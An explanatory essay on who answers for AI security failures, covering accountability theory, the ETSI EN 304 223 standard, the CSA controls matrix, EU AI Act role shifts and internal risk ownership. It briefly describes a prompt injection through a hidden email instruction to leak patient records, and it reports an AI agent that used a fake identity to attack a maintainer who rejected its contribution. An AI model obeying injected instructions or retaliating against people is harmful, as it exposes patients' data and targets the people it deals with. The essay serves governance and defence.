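# Human responsibility for AI systems: who answers for security decisions and how oversight is assigned

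## What it means to answer for an AI system

Human responsibility for AI systems concerns which people and organisations must keep an AI system from doing harm, and which of them must explain themselves, pay or be punished when it does harm anyway. People have long asked this about machines, but it has become pressing in computer security because companies now let AI systems read their mail, search their databases and run commands. An outsider who takes control of such a system gets whatever access it had. Laws, technical standards and company rules are meant to settle in advance who is in charge of what. They rely on four ideas that people treat as one in everyday speech.

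In this invented case, the four fall to different parties. A medical clinic buys an AI assistant that reads incoming email and books appointments. The IT manager's job is to limit which files the assistant can open. A receptionist watches its outgoing messages and can stop any of them. One afternoon the assistant emails forty patients' records to a stranger, and the receptionist misses it. The director has to explain to the data protection regulator how this could happen. The clinic, as a company, pays the patients compensation.

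The IT manager had *responsibility*, a duty, held before anything goes wrong, to do or prevent something. The receptionist and the screen made up the *human oversight*, the arrangements that let a person understand, check, override or stop an AI system. The director had *accountability*, the obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The company had *liability*, a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. The director may never have worked with the assistant. The receptionist may have had four seconds per message, in which case it would seem rather unfair to blame her for the miss.

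The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often conflate responsibility with liability, and Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) points out that French, German and Dutch have no exact equivalent of "accountability". *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, distinguishes three philosophical senses of responsibility: causal responsibility (playing a part in what happened), role responsibility (the duties of a position) and moral responsibility (being a fair target for blame or praise). Most of the philosophical argument about AI is about blame, but the IT manager's duty is role responsibility, which exists whether or not anyone blames him.

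### Accountability as a relation

Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a boss, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist.

This narrow definition excludes much of what is called accountability. A company that publishes a long report on the safety of its AI is being transparent, but it is not accountable unless a particular body can question it about the report. Control also differs from accountability, because a rule that stops the assistant from opening certain files directs people's conduct without requiring anyone to explain it. Scholars disagree about whether the threat of sanctions belongs in the definition. Bovens thinks it does, because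 the possibility of a sanction, even if none is imposed, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He prefers the milder word "consequences", since many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone but still get people redress.

Any description of accountability has to specify who answers, to whom, for what, by what standard and with what consequence. The director answers to the regulator for the clinic's handling of patient data, under data protection law, and may face a fine. If the forum changes, most of the other details change too. A medical board would ask whether the doctors protected confidentiality, and a journalist would ask why the clinic bought the system. Bovens calls this the problem of "many eyes", because different forums want different information and apply different criteria. Courts have the clearest criteria, because statutes and precedents spell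 them out. A regulator can easily demand an explanation of an AI security failure, but it will struggle to judge the explanation if nobody has settled what a careful clinic would have done.

The actor need not be the person at fault. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) note that a society may choose someone for their wealth, rank or ability to explain. They add that people who cause harm through faulty conduct are natural candidates for the actor, and that those they harm, or their representatives, should have a place in the forum.

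### Why AI security decisions are hard to own

A security decision is a choice that changes what an attacker or a misbehaving system can do. At the clinic, people make several of these decisions, and each feels like routine admin at the time. Someone gives the assistant permission to open the records folder. Someone accepts a known weakness by putting the assistant into use after learning that certain emails can confuse it. Someone releases the supplier's update to the front desk without testing it again. Someone turns off the safeguard that required a person to approve every attachment, because it was slowing everyone down.

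Ordinary software involves all of these decisions too, but with AI the person deciding can know less about the system. A programmer can read conventional code line by line and find the mistake. Andreas Matthias (2004) explains in *The responsibility gap* that a neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly. Testers can only feed it inputs and watch what comes out, so whoever approves a release has to rely on a sample of the system's behavior.

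That makes fault hard to establish. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. When it misdiagnoses someone, its developers can say they always expected some errors. If its accuracy then drops in use, they can blame a "bug" rather than anyone's negligence. The problem is worse in security, because attackers look for the inputs a system gets wrong instead of sending a random sample.

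*Prompt injection* is an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads, so that the system follows them. The language model behind a clinic's AI assistant takes in the clinic's standing instructions, a receptionist's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of text. Markers can show where each part came from, but the model may still treat text in the email as instructions. If the email contains white text on a white background telling the assistant to send forty patient records to an outside address, the assistant might well obey without the receptionist ever seeing the instruction. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, and filters catch some of them, but neither is guaranteed to work.

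The more a system can do, the more places such text can come from. An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions through software tools with limited human direction. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists an agent's sources of instruction as the system prompt, the user's prompt, the model's own output, tools, other agents and sensor data. The attack can succeed without anyone at the clinic writing faulty code, because one system could read strangers' mail, open patient records and send messages. Three different people may have granted those permissions, each of which is harmless alone.

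The model also often comes from another company. One firm trains it, another builds it into a booking product, and the clinic buys that product. Cooper and colleagues point to the gap between a model's general design and the specific job a buyer gives it. If the model's creator never said clearly what the model was for, the creator could bear some of the blame for a bad fit. The clinic cannot inspect the model, and the firm that trained it does not know the clinic is using it. Tracing a failure back through such a supply chain is itself a hard problem.

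Companies sometimes try to avoid responsibility for their software. The Blog of the APA's *Black Boxes Clear Duties* (2025) cites Air Canada, which denied liability after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information. A Canadian tribunal made the airline pay anyway. SafeRent, which sells a tenant screening tool, argued that it only made recommendations and should not answer for the landlord's final decision.

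### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *many hands* problem, in which no one seems to answer for a harm because many people contributed to it (reprinted in *The Problem of Many Hands*, 2004). He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is difficult even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

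In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. In a passage that Cooper and colleagues quote, she wrote that such a mishap's "immediate causal antecedents do not converge with its locus of decision making". In other words, the event that set off the harm happened in a different place from the choices that made it possible. Nissenbaum found this at several levels of a computer system. No single person in a company makes all the development decisions. Separate groups of engineers write separate modules, some modules come from outside, and programs depend on other programs. Hardware can fail too, and it may be hard to tell a hardware fault from a software one. Machine learning adds to the problem because a developer may build on a ready-made model that is itself the work of many hands. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless think tracing such harms is a technical challenge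 that people can meet.

The problem of many hands can arise even when several people are plainly at fault, because it is hard to work out how much each of them is to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, another person had not checked them, and the designers had put no lights in the captain's cabin.

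Instead of judging individuals, a forum can hold the whole organisation to account, and courts often do. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts fines on organisations but objects to stopping there, because that treats all the members as equally guilty or excuses them all. He also rejects an excuse common in organisations, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have," because if it excused one person it would excuse everyone else who used it, and nobody would be responsible.

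### The responsibility gap

Matthias worried instead that for some machines there is no guilty person to find. Traditionally, he says, the operating manual divides responsibility between manufacturer and operator. It describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control over it. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode. Both judgments rest on the principle that it is fair to blame people only for what they could control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act otherwise.

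Machines that learn while they work upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The operator gave no bad command. The manufacturer supplied a sound learning algorithm, but the lift's behaviour had since changed. The manufacturer also could not have removed the errors beforehand, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such actions to take responsibility for them. Society can either give up the machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which no person seems to have had the control or knowledge that blame requires.

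Matthias argues that having a human check the machine does not solve the problem. A cancer detector built for rural areas without a pathologist is useful because no expert is there to check its work. Other machines run too fast for a person to follow, or have information that the person lacks.

The main reply is that people who choose to deploy an unpredictable system answer for that choice. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who knows he could have a seizure, drives anyway, and injures a cyclist when he has one. He had no control of the car during the crash, but he can still fairly be blamed because he knew the risk and could weigh it before driving. The owner of a self-driving car is in much the same position. She cannot predict which accident will happen, but she knows, or should know, what kinds of accident such cars have.

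This seems right, and it covers a lot of AI security. Prompt injection is a known kind of attack, so a clinic that connects one assistant to both strangers' email and patient records cannot excuse itself by saying it did not foresee a particular email. Thompson applies the same test to executives, who are responsible if they foresaw that blunders of that kind were probable, even if they did not foresee the specific one.

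The chapter concedes, however, that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Whether they were foreseeable depends largely on how broadly they are described. A deployer could have foreseen that the assistant might leak data, but not that the leak would come from a technique no one had ever tried. The deployer is therefore responsible for every harm if the descriptions are broad enough, and for none if they are narrow enough.

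The reply also assumes that the user could have chosen not to use the system. Matthias partly anticipated this objection. He granted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without advertising their dangers, but he called that a separate point and added that there might have been no safe alternative. The epileptic driver could have taken the bus, but if every booking system on the market includes an AI assistant, the clinic has no similar alternative, and it is harder to hold the clinic responsible for using one.

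Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. On his view, if one company releases a model, another builds the product and a third deploys it, all three are answerable. His model is a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but he owes the parents an explanation, and it would be appalling for him to shrug. Kiener's rule is that anyone who helped to cause a harm, and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, must answer for it. In one of his cases, a car's software speeds the car up in a brief gap in the fog, and the owner has fitted tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither would have caused the crash alone, but the developer and the owner must each answer for all of it, however many others contributed.

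For Kiener, answering means explaining and acknowledging. It does not settle who deserves blame or who pays, so the clinic's patients could receive five sincere explanations and still get no compensation.

All of this also assumes that someone can find the people concerned. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible for as long as they last, however hard anyone tries. The paper draws 20 such conditions from published research and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and finds 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. That count comes from applying the paper's own questions to three public documents about one system, chosen partly because of a notorious incident, so it is weak evidence about AI systems in general. In that incident, an OpenClaw agent using an invented human identity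 attacked a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. Somebody had chosen to deploy the agent, so the reply to Matthias applies in full, but it did not help the maintainer because the operator could not be identified.

Developers and users have the same duties even when nobody can be blamed for an outcome. If anything, people who build unpredictable systems must think harder in advance than other designers about what could go wrong, according to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*. Thompson's remedy for the problem of many hands also relies on duties. He would assign particular people in advance to oversee an organisation's structure and fix its defects or recommend fixes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect the job. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because the best information tends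 to come from friends in the organisation. Thompson acknowledges the irony that his remedy involves even more people, though with better-defined jobs.

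## How security standards divide duties between organisations

Thompson wanted institutions to assign duties before anything went wrong. In AI security, standards bodies have started to do this for whole organisations. The main European attempt is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), published by the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a non-profit that writes technical standards. The standard sorts everyone involved with an AI system into five groups and lists what each group must do to protect the system from attack, so a clinic or a bank can look up its duties.

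### From a British code to a European standard

The text began in Britain, where the National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines on developing AI securely in November 2023, written with its American counterpart. Officials then drafted a code and asked for views on it between May and August 2024. The UK government published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025 and planned to submit it to ETSI as the basis of a global standard.

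ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. A specification becomes a European standard only after national standards bodies have reviewed it and voted, as Hall explains in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*. ETSI adopted the resulting European standard on 8 December 2025, and the national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. Most of its provisions match the British provisions word for word.

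About 80% of respondents to the British consultation backed the plan, and support for each principle ranged from 83% to 90%. The respondents were self-selected, however, and were judging a code that no one had tried. The figures suggest that they found the code acceptable, but do not measure whether it stops attacks.

### Five groups and thirteen principles

Under the standard, a *developer* creates or adapts an AI model or system. A *system operator* deploys the system in its own infrastructure or maintains it there. A *data custodian* controls permissions for the data the system uses, maintains that data's integrity, or sets policies for handling it. *End-users* are the employees and consumers who use the system.

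ETSI defines the fifth group, *affected entities*, as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. Taken literally, this excludes a woman whose loan application an AI system rejects, because the decision affects her directly. If she never used the system herself, she isn't an end-user either. The wording appears to be a drafting error carried over from the British code.

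End-users and affected entities appear in the standard mainly as people to inform and protect. Only one provision gives end-users a duty, which is to protect sensitive data from unauthorised access, and developers, operators and custodians share that duty.

One organisation can hold several roles. A hospital that trains a model and runs it on its own wards is both a developer and an operator. A firm that installs someone else's AI for a client under contract also counts as an operator, even though the client runs the system too. The UK government published a table of examples to help companies identify their roles, but the table is inconsistent. It lists a software vendor that builds AI and uses it in-house as both developer and operator. It lists an organisation that creates an AI system "for in-house use" only as a developer, although the Code's definition makes it both. A company that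 only sells models, without developing or deploying them, is probably outside the Code.

The duties are set out in 72 provisions under 13 principles, which run from design to disposal. Twelve of the principles have a line under the title that begins "Primarily applies to" and names the groups with the main responsibility. Principle 10, on communication with end-users, has no such line, but nearly all of its provisions apply to operators.

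These lines only partly show who must do what. Developers appear on all twelve, operators on eleven and data custodians on three, and only Principle 8, on documentation, names a single group. The specific duties are in the individual provisions, which don't always match the line above them. Principle 7, on securing the supply chain, lists data custodians among the groups it primarily applies to, but none of its six provisions mentions them. Principle 2 doesn't list custodians but requires them to make sure that the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data.

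The UK government defines "shall" as a requirement and "should" as a recommendation, as standards bodies usually do. A company must satisfy every "shall" that applies to it to claim it meets the standard, but it can skip the "shoulds". By a simple count, 49 of the 72 provisions contain a "shall" and the other 23 only recommend. Some of the recommendations are important, including hiring independent security testers, monitoring the system for changes in its behaviour, and four of the five provisions in the principle on human oversight.

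### What each company has to tell the next

Suppose a bank wants a chat assistant that answers customers' questions, looks up their balances and orders replacement cards. It buys one from an integrator, a firm that builds software from other companies' components. The integrator builds the assistant on a third company's language model.

The model company is a developer. The integrator is also a developer because it adapts the model, and it is a system operator too if its contract includes installing or maintaining the assistant. The bank is a system operator and the custodian of its customers' records. The customers are end-users, as are the call-centre staff who use the assistant.

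Suppose the model company's testers find a prompt injection that works through uploaded documents, and they cannot fully train it away. Provision 5.1.3-2 requires that system operators be told about threats developers cannot resolve, so that they can work out how an attacker might exploit them in their own systems. Operators must also tell end-users. The message should describe the risk, its possible effects and what to do about it. If this works, the integrator warns the bank, the bank stops the assistant from looking up balances in any chat that contains an uploaded document, and customers learn not to upload files from strangers.

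The provision could fail in several ways. ETSI wrote it in the passive voice ("this shall be communicated to System Operators"), so it doesn't specify who must send the warning, though presumably it means the developer who cannot fix the problem. It also sets no deadline. The model company may know the integrator but not know that the bank exists, and if the integrator bought its access through a reseller, the warning has to pass through a company to which the standard seems to give no duties. The duty also depends on the developer admitting that it cannot resolve the threat, and a developer that hopes to fix the weakness in the next version could decide that the provision doesn't apply yet. Finally, a warning that reaches every customer of a large bank will reach some attackers too, and the provision leaves that trade-off to the companies.

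Due diligence works in the opposite direction, with the buyer checking the supplier. Under provision 5.1.2-7, a developer or operator that works with an external provider must investigate that provider and should ensure that it follows the standard. The bank must therefore investigate the integrator, and the integrator must investigate the model company. Only the investigation is compulsory, so the bank could discover that the integrator ignores half of the standard, record that, and buy the assistant anyway without breaching this provision. It is less clear whether the bank must also investigate the model company, with which it has no dealings. Provision 5.1.2-4 probably requires it to, because anyone who uses an external component must assess that component's AI-specific risks, and the model is a component of the bank's system.

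The integrator also wants the assistant to serve customers in Portuguese, so it adds a free translation model from the internet with no record of how it was trained. Provision 5.2.3-2 covers models and components like this one, which lack good documentation or security. An operator that uses one must be able to justify the choice in writing. ETSI's example of a justification is that no other supplier existed. Developers and operators must then add mitigating controls and assess the risk, and the operator must share the documentation with end-users.

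Only operators have to provide the written justification. If the integrator acts purely as a developer, the bank must defend the integrator's choice of translation model, even though the bank may never have heard of the model. The bank can protect itself only by asking what is in the product before buying it.

Developers must test everything they release, and the bank must test the assistant before it goes live, "with support from Developers". Under provision 5.2.5-3, developers *should* share their findings with operators to inform the operators' own tests. This is only a recommendation, so the bank could launch the assistant without seeing any of the model company's test results, and every company involved would still conform to the standard. Similarly, developers must keep design documents and *should* make them available to operators and custodians.

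Developers don't have to share test findings, but they must notify operators of security updates, supply the information operators need to guide their users, and publish a digital fingerprint of each model component so that the recipient can check it is genuine. Test findings are probably treated differently because a detailed list of what breaks a model is useful to attackers and competitors, and developers want to decide who sees it. However, it is also the information the bank most needs.

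### Shared duties and duties that nobody clearly holds

The table sets out eight duties for the bank's assistant. "Must" stands for ETSI's "shall".

| Duty | Model company | Integrator | Bank | Who clearly holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn of threats that developers cannot fix (5.1.3-2) | Must warn operators | Must pass the warning on | Must warn customers | Each in turn, with no deadline |
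| Investigate outside providers (5.1.2-7) | Must check its own suppliers | Must check the model company | Must check the integrator | Each company, for its direct suppliers |
| Justify a poorly documented component (5.2.3-2) | No duty as a developer | Only if it is also an operator | Must justify it | The bank, even if the integrator chose the component |
| Limit the assistant's permissions (5.1.2-6) | Must in theory, but cannot see them | Must | Must | Integrator and bank share it |
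| Test before release or launch (5.2.5-1, 5.2.5-2) | Must test the model | Must test the product | Must test before going live | Each company, for its own stage |
| Share test findings (5.2.5-3) | Should | Should | Receives them | No one has to do it |
| Retest after a major update (5.4.1-2) | Should | Should | No explicit duty | No one |
| Match the use to the sensitivity of the training data (5.1.2-5) | Must, for data it controls | Must, for data it adds | Must, for its own records | No one, for text from the public web |

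Limiting permissions is the shared duty most likely to cause trouble. Developers and operators must both ensure that the assistant gets only the access it needs. The integrator knows what the product needs, and the bank knows which records are sensitive. The integrator might ask for access to whole customer files because a future feature could use them, and the bank's IT department might grant it because the installation guide lists it as a requirement. Each would have relied on the other's judgement. One advantage of sharing the duty is that the bank has a chance to catch the integrator's mistake, but ETSI offers no rule for deciding who should have done what.

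Retesting is a worse problem because it may be nobody's duty. Suppose the model company replaces its model with a new version overnight. Developers should treat a major update as a new model, test it again, and help operators evaluate the change. The bank already did its own testing before launch. It must also rerun evaluations on released models that it intends to use. A strict reader could take that to include every new version, but a busy bank might not.

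The model company also used text scraped from the web. ETSI accepts that a system can have many data custodians and that some of the data may come from public databases. The owner of an internet forum controls permissions for its posts, but doesn't know that they helped train a bank's assistant and can hardly judge whether that use is appropriate. Developers must record where public data came from so that, if someone later reports planted data, they can check whether they used it. This record helps after an attack, but no one is responsible for deciding whether the data suited the job.

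In the standard, "developer" covers both the company that trains a model and the company that builds a product on it. A requirement for developers therefore applies to both companies. The standard has no method for dividing the work between them, so they have to divide it by contract.

### A finer division in the AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry non-profit, splits up the developer's role. Its AI Controls Matrix is a spreadsheet of security measures, or controls, with a field for who owns each one. According to Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026), the version the CSA released in mid-2026 has 247 controls in 18 domains and guidance for five roles: model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider, AI customer and cloud service provider.

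In the bank's case, the model company would be the model provider, the integrator the application provider and the bank the AI customer. The orchestrated service provider, which could be the integrator or another firm, runs the layer that connects models to applications. The cloud service provider rents out the computers. According to Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, which describes the previous version, some controls belong to a single party, such as the model provider or the customer, and others are shared. Cloud computing companies have long divided security duties with their customers in this way.

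This is an improvement for a supply chain like the bank's because the model company and the integrator can have different duties. The matrix also includes a specific control against prompt injection. ETSI mentions prompt injection in its introduction but covers it only through a general duty to withstand attacks.

The guidance differs less between roles than the list of roles suggests, at least for audits. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) has one part for all providers and another for model providers, but for several of the audit controls the second part repeats the first. Model, application and orchestrated service providers all receive the same instructions to plan audits, collect evidence and assign repairs. These instructions give a company little help in working out where its share of the work ends.

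The CSA has also compared the 247 controls in its matrix with the EU AI Act. Bregkou reports that 50 have a full counterpart in the Act, 112 have a partial one and 85 have none, because the Act doesn't prescribe measures such as data-centre security or encryption. The CSA has an interest in promoting its matrix and presents this as a reason to use it, but the gaps also suggest that a company could comply with the Act and still have poor security.

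### When a deployer becomes a provider

The AI Act attaches legal obligations to the roles it defines. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system in its work. These roles correspond roughly to ETSI's developer and system operator. The heaviest obligations fall on providers of *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes AI for employment, education and credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

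Roles under the Act can change after a system is sold. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's online copy of the current text, lists three ways a deployer or another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The company can put its own name or trademark on the system, although a contract may then allocate the obligations differently. It can make a "substantial modification" to a system that is already high-risk. Or it can change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that the system becomes high-risk.

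The bank could easily do the last of these. An assistant that tells people how to replace a card is unlikely to be high-risk. If a manager then has it score loan applicants, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though nobody has changed the code. The bank must then put the system through a *conformity assessment*, a formal check that it meets the Act's requirements, and the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system.

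The original provider must still help the new provider. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 specify that this includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. These duties go further than ETSI's recommendation to share test findings, and they will be legally binding.

The original provider owes none of this, however, if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the integrator's terms of sale might be enough. The bank would then have all of a provider's obligations but no right under that rule to the documents it needs to meet them. This seems fair to the integrator, which never agreed to help with loan decisions. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and assistance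 the provider needs, so the bank would have to negotiate for these. If the integrator refuses, the bank should find another product for its loans.

Cases are harder when no one decides to change the system's purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) compares two companies that license a general-purpose AI system. One builds a tool that ranks job applicants, which clearly makes the company a provider. The other gives its staff a general assistant, and some people in human resources use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates. Schnurr thinks the law is unclear on whether that company has become a provider. The bank would face the same doubt if its loan officers began asking the assistant to summarise applicants' files.

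AI agents make it harder to assign duties. An agent with access to all of an organisation's systems might contribute to a high-risk purpose that no one gave it. Schnurr argues that Article 25 of the EU AI Act fits such systems badly because it depends on a deliberate choice about what the system is for.

Updates raise a similar problem. Whether a modification counts as substantial depends partly on whether the original conformity assessment anticipated it. Schnurr points out that the provider decides how broadly to draw up that assessment, and so has some say in who bears the cost of reassessment later. In one of his examples, four AI systems from different vendors pass results to one another in a hospital. A planned update makes the system that scores patients' risk before surgery more accurate, but it makes the ward's warning system worse, because that system adjusts its alarms to those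 scores. The update probably isn't a substantial modification, and nobody has changed the warning system itself.

Schnurr worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. He wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, in a series that had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft. Companies that sell general-purpose AI would like their customers to be able to use it without taking on a provider's obligations. His worry is still reasonable, because a bank that became a provider whenever an employee pasted in the wrong file would have to either ban the assistant or ignore the law.

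Lawyers have also found a duty with no clear holder in the Act's rules on models. In guidelines issued in July 2025 (republished by PPC Land, 2025), the European Commission explained that providers of general-purpose models must keep documentation up to date for integrators, the companies that build on those models. An integrator that fine-tunes a model, or trains it further on its own examples, becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is big enough. For smaller changes, Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for ensuring that the modified model complies. The model company may not know about the change, and the integrator isn't the model's provider, so possibly no one updates the documentation.

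The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems because the supporting standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. The obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk uses such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 25 is among the postponed rules, so until December 2027 the bank could score loan applicants with its assistant without taking on a provider's duties under the Act.

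Some rules already bind the companies in the example. The chapter on general-purpose models, which contains the model company's documentation duty, has applied since August 2025. Providers have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system since 2 August 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the postponement doesn't cover this duty, so the bank's customers should already know that they are chatting with a machine.

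### How much force the ETSI standard has

The UK government calls its Code voluntary, and the European version, EN 304 223, is also voluntary for companies. National standards bodies had to endorse EN 304 223, but that only makes it the recognised standard in each country. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation associated with the standard.

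Following EN 304 223 doesn't automatically count as complying with the AI Act, so a bank that followed the standard in full would still have to show separately that it complies with the Act. If a high-risk system meets a *harmonised* standard, one that has gone through a special EU process and appeared in the Official Journal, the authorities presume that the system complies with the matching requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its publisher updated in October 2026, lists only one new harmonised standard for high-risk AI so far, on quality management.

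The standard can still become binding through contracts. Hall expects organisations to refer to it in procurement, supplier requirements and audits. If the bank's contract obliges the integrator to meet every "shall", the bank can sue for breach of contract when the integrator fails to do so. The bank could also turn some of the "shoulds" into obligations, and sharing test findings would be a good one to start with. A large bank has the bargaining power to insist on this, but a small clinic that buys a booking assistant off the shelf probably has to accept the seller's terms.

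A court or regulator could also use the 72 provisions as evidence of what a careful company does. This may be the standard's most useful feature, but it depends on how strict the provisions are, and some leave a lot of discretion. Provision 5.1.3-1.3 requires operators to apply controls to the risks they find, taking into account the cost and their "corporate risk tolerance". If two banks found the same weakness, one could spend heavily on fixing it while the other did very little, and both could plausibly claim to conform.

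Conformity assessment would matter here. ETSI refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on how to check an AI system against the provisions, but Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that it was still in development. Without an agreed method, each company decides for itself what it means to meet the standard, and the bank's auditor and the integrator's auditor could reach different conclusions about the same assistant. A common method would make companies' claims comparable and give buyers something definite to demand, though it wouldn't oblige anyone to undergo an assessment. The CSA has a similar scheme for its matrix, under which a company can publish a self-assessment or go further and pay for an outside audit.

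Even a perfect assessment would stop at the level of the organisation, because developers, operators and custodians are nearly always companies and none of the 72 provisions requires a company to name the person who will carry out a duty. ETSI mentions senior leaders once, to note that they too have responsibilities to help protect their staff and infrastructure. The Cloud Security Alliance gets a little closer by advising providers to assign each audit finding to "specific individuals or teams", but this still lets a provider name a team instead of a person. If the bank's assistant leaked account details, a regulator could work out from the standard that the bank and the integrator should both have limited its access, but not whose job that was at either company.

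## How a named person is made responsible inside an organisation

The bank in the last section must limit what its assistant can open, so a person has to find the settings, remove the access and check later that nobody has restored it. If the directors don't say who should do this, the head of customer service may assume that the IT department is doing it, while the IT department assumes that the security team is.

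### From a company's duty to a person's job

Assigning responsibility starts with an inventory, because the bank can't name an owner for a system it doesn't know it has. The card assistant is easy to list, since the bank bought it. A note-taking tool that one branch manager installed is harder to find, and so is an AI feature that a supplier added to software the bank already used. A useful entry lists what the system does, whose model it runs on, which records it can open and which actions it can take without human approval.

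The directors then name a *risk owner* for each system, who must manage its risk and may accept whatever risk remains. The head of customer service is usually a better choice than someone in the security team, because she wanted the assistant, gets the credit when it shortens the queues and controls the budget that would pay for making it safer. If the security team owned the risk, they would have to answer for damage caused by a system that mainly benefits her. But she has a reason to play down the danger and may never have heard of prompt injection, so the bank needs an expert to advise her and a limit on how much risk she can accept.

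The named person's powers have to be in writing. She might be able to suspend the assistant, refuse a supplier's update, order a test and spend up to a fixed sum on repairs. A good check is whether she could get the assistant switched off at eleven on a Saturday night. If the engineer on duty would wait for a committee that meets on Monday, she doesn't control the risk she answers for.

Some risk will remain whatever the named person does. Suppose testers find that one in 200 malicious documents still gets a bank's AI assistant to reveal an account balance. The bank could block uploads, add a human check or accept the weakness, and it needs a rule about who may accept it. It might let the head of customer service accept a weakness that could expose up to 100 customers, reserve anything up to 10,000 for the chief risk officer, and send larger risks to the board. Whoever accepts the risk signs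 a dated statement of the reasons, and the acceptance lapses after six months or when the model changes. The estimates of exposure will be rough, because nobody knows how many attackers will try, but the limits stop a middle manager from accepting a risk to the whole customer base.

For years, US federal agencies have made a named person responsible for ordinary computer systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tells them to have a senior "authorizing official" decide whether a system may operate. Staff can prepare all the evidence, but the official cannot delegate the decision to accept the risk.

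The bank also needs an escalation route for when its security chief thinks the head of customer service is accepting too much risk. The route should specify who decides, how quickly, and whether the assistant stays on in the meantime. When the head of customer service leaves, someone else has to own the risks until a successor arrives, or the inventory will still name the person who left. The successor needs the list of accepted risks, their expiry dates and any unfinished tests.

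### The responsibility matrix

Companies often record these assignments in a *responsibility matrix*, a table of tasks and people. The usual version, RACI, is named after its four roles. The *responsible* person does the work, and the *accountable* person must make sure it happens and has the final say. *Consulted* people give advice beforehand, and *informed* people are told about it. Each task should have exactly one accountable person. "Responsible" has a narrower meaning in RACI than elsewhere in this subject, because the accountable person also has a duty before anything goes wrong.

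Here is a small matrix for releasing a new version of the model behind the bank's assistant.

| Task | Head of customer service (risk owner) | Engineering lead | Security chief | Data protection officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the supplier's update and hold it back | Informed | Accountable and responsible | Informed | – |
| Test the new version against known attacks | Informed | Responsible | Accountable | Informed |
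| Check which records it can open | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |
| Accept the remaining risk and approve the release | Accountable and responsible | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted |
| Go back to the old version if something goes wrong | Informed | Responsible | Accountable | Informed |

The second row makes someone responsible for retesting after a major update, a duty that ETSI's standard does not clearly assign to anyone. The first row may assign responsibility only on paper. If the model company can replace its model without warning, the engineering lead has no power to hold back the change, yet the bank has made him accountable for doing so. Only a term in the bank's contract with the model company would fix this.

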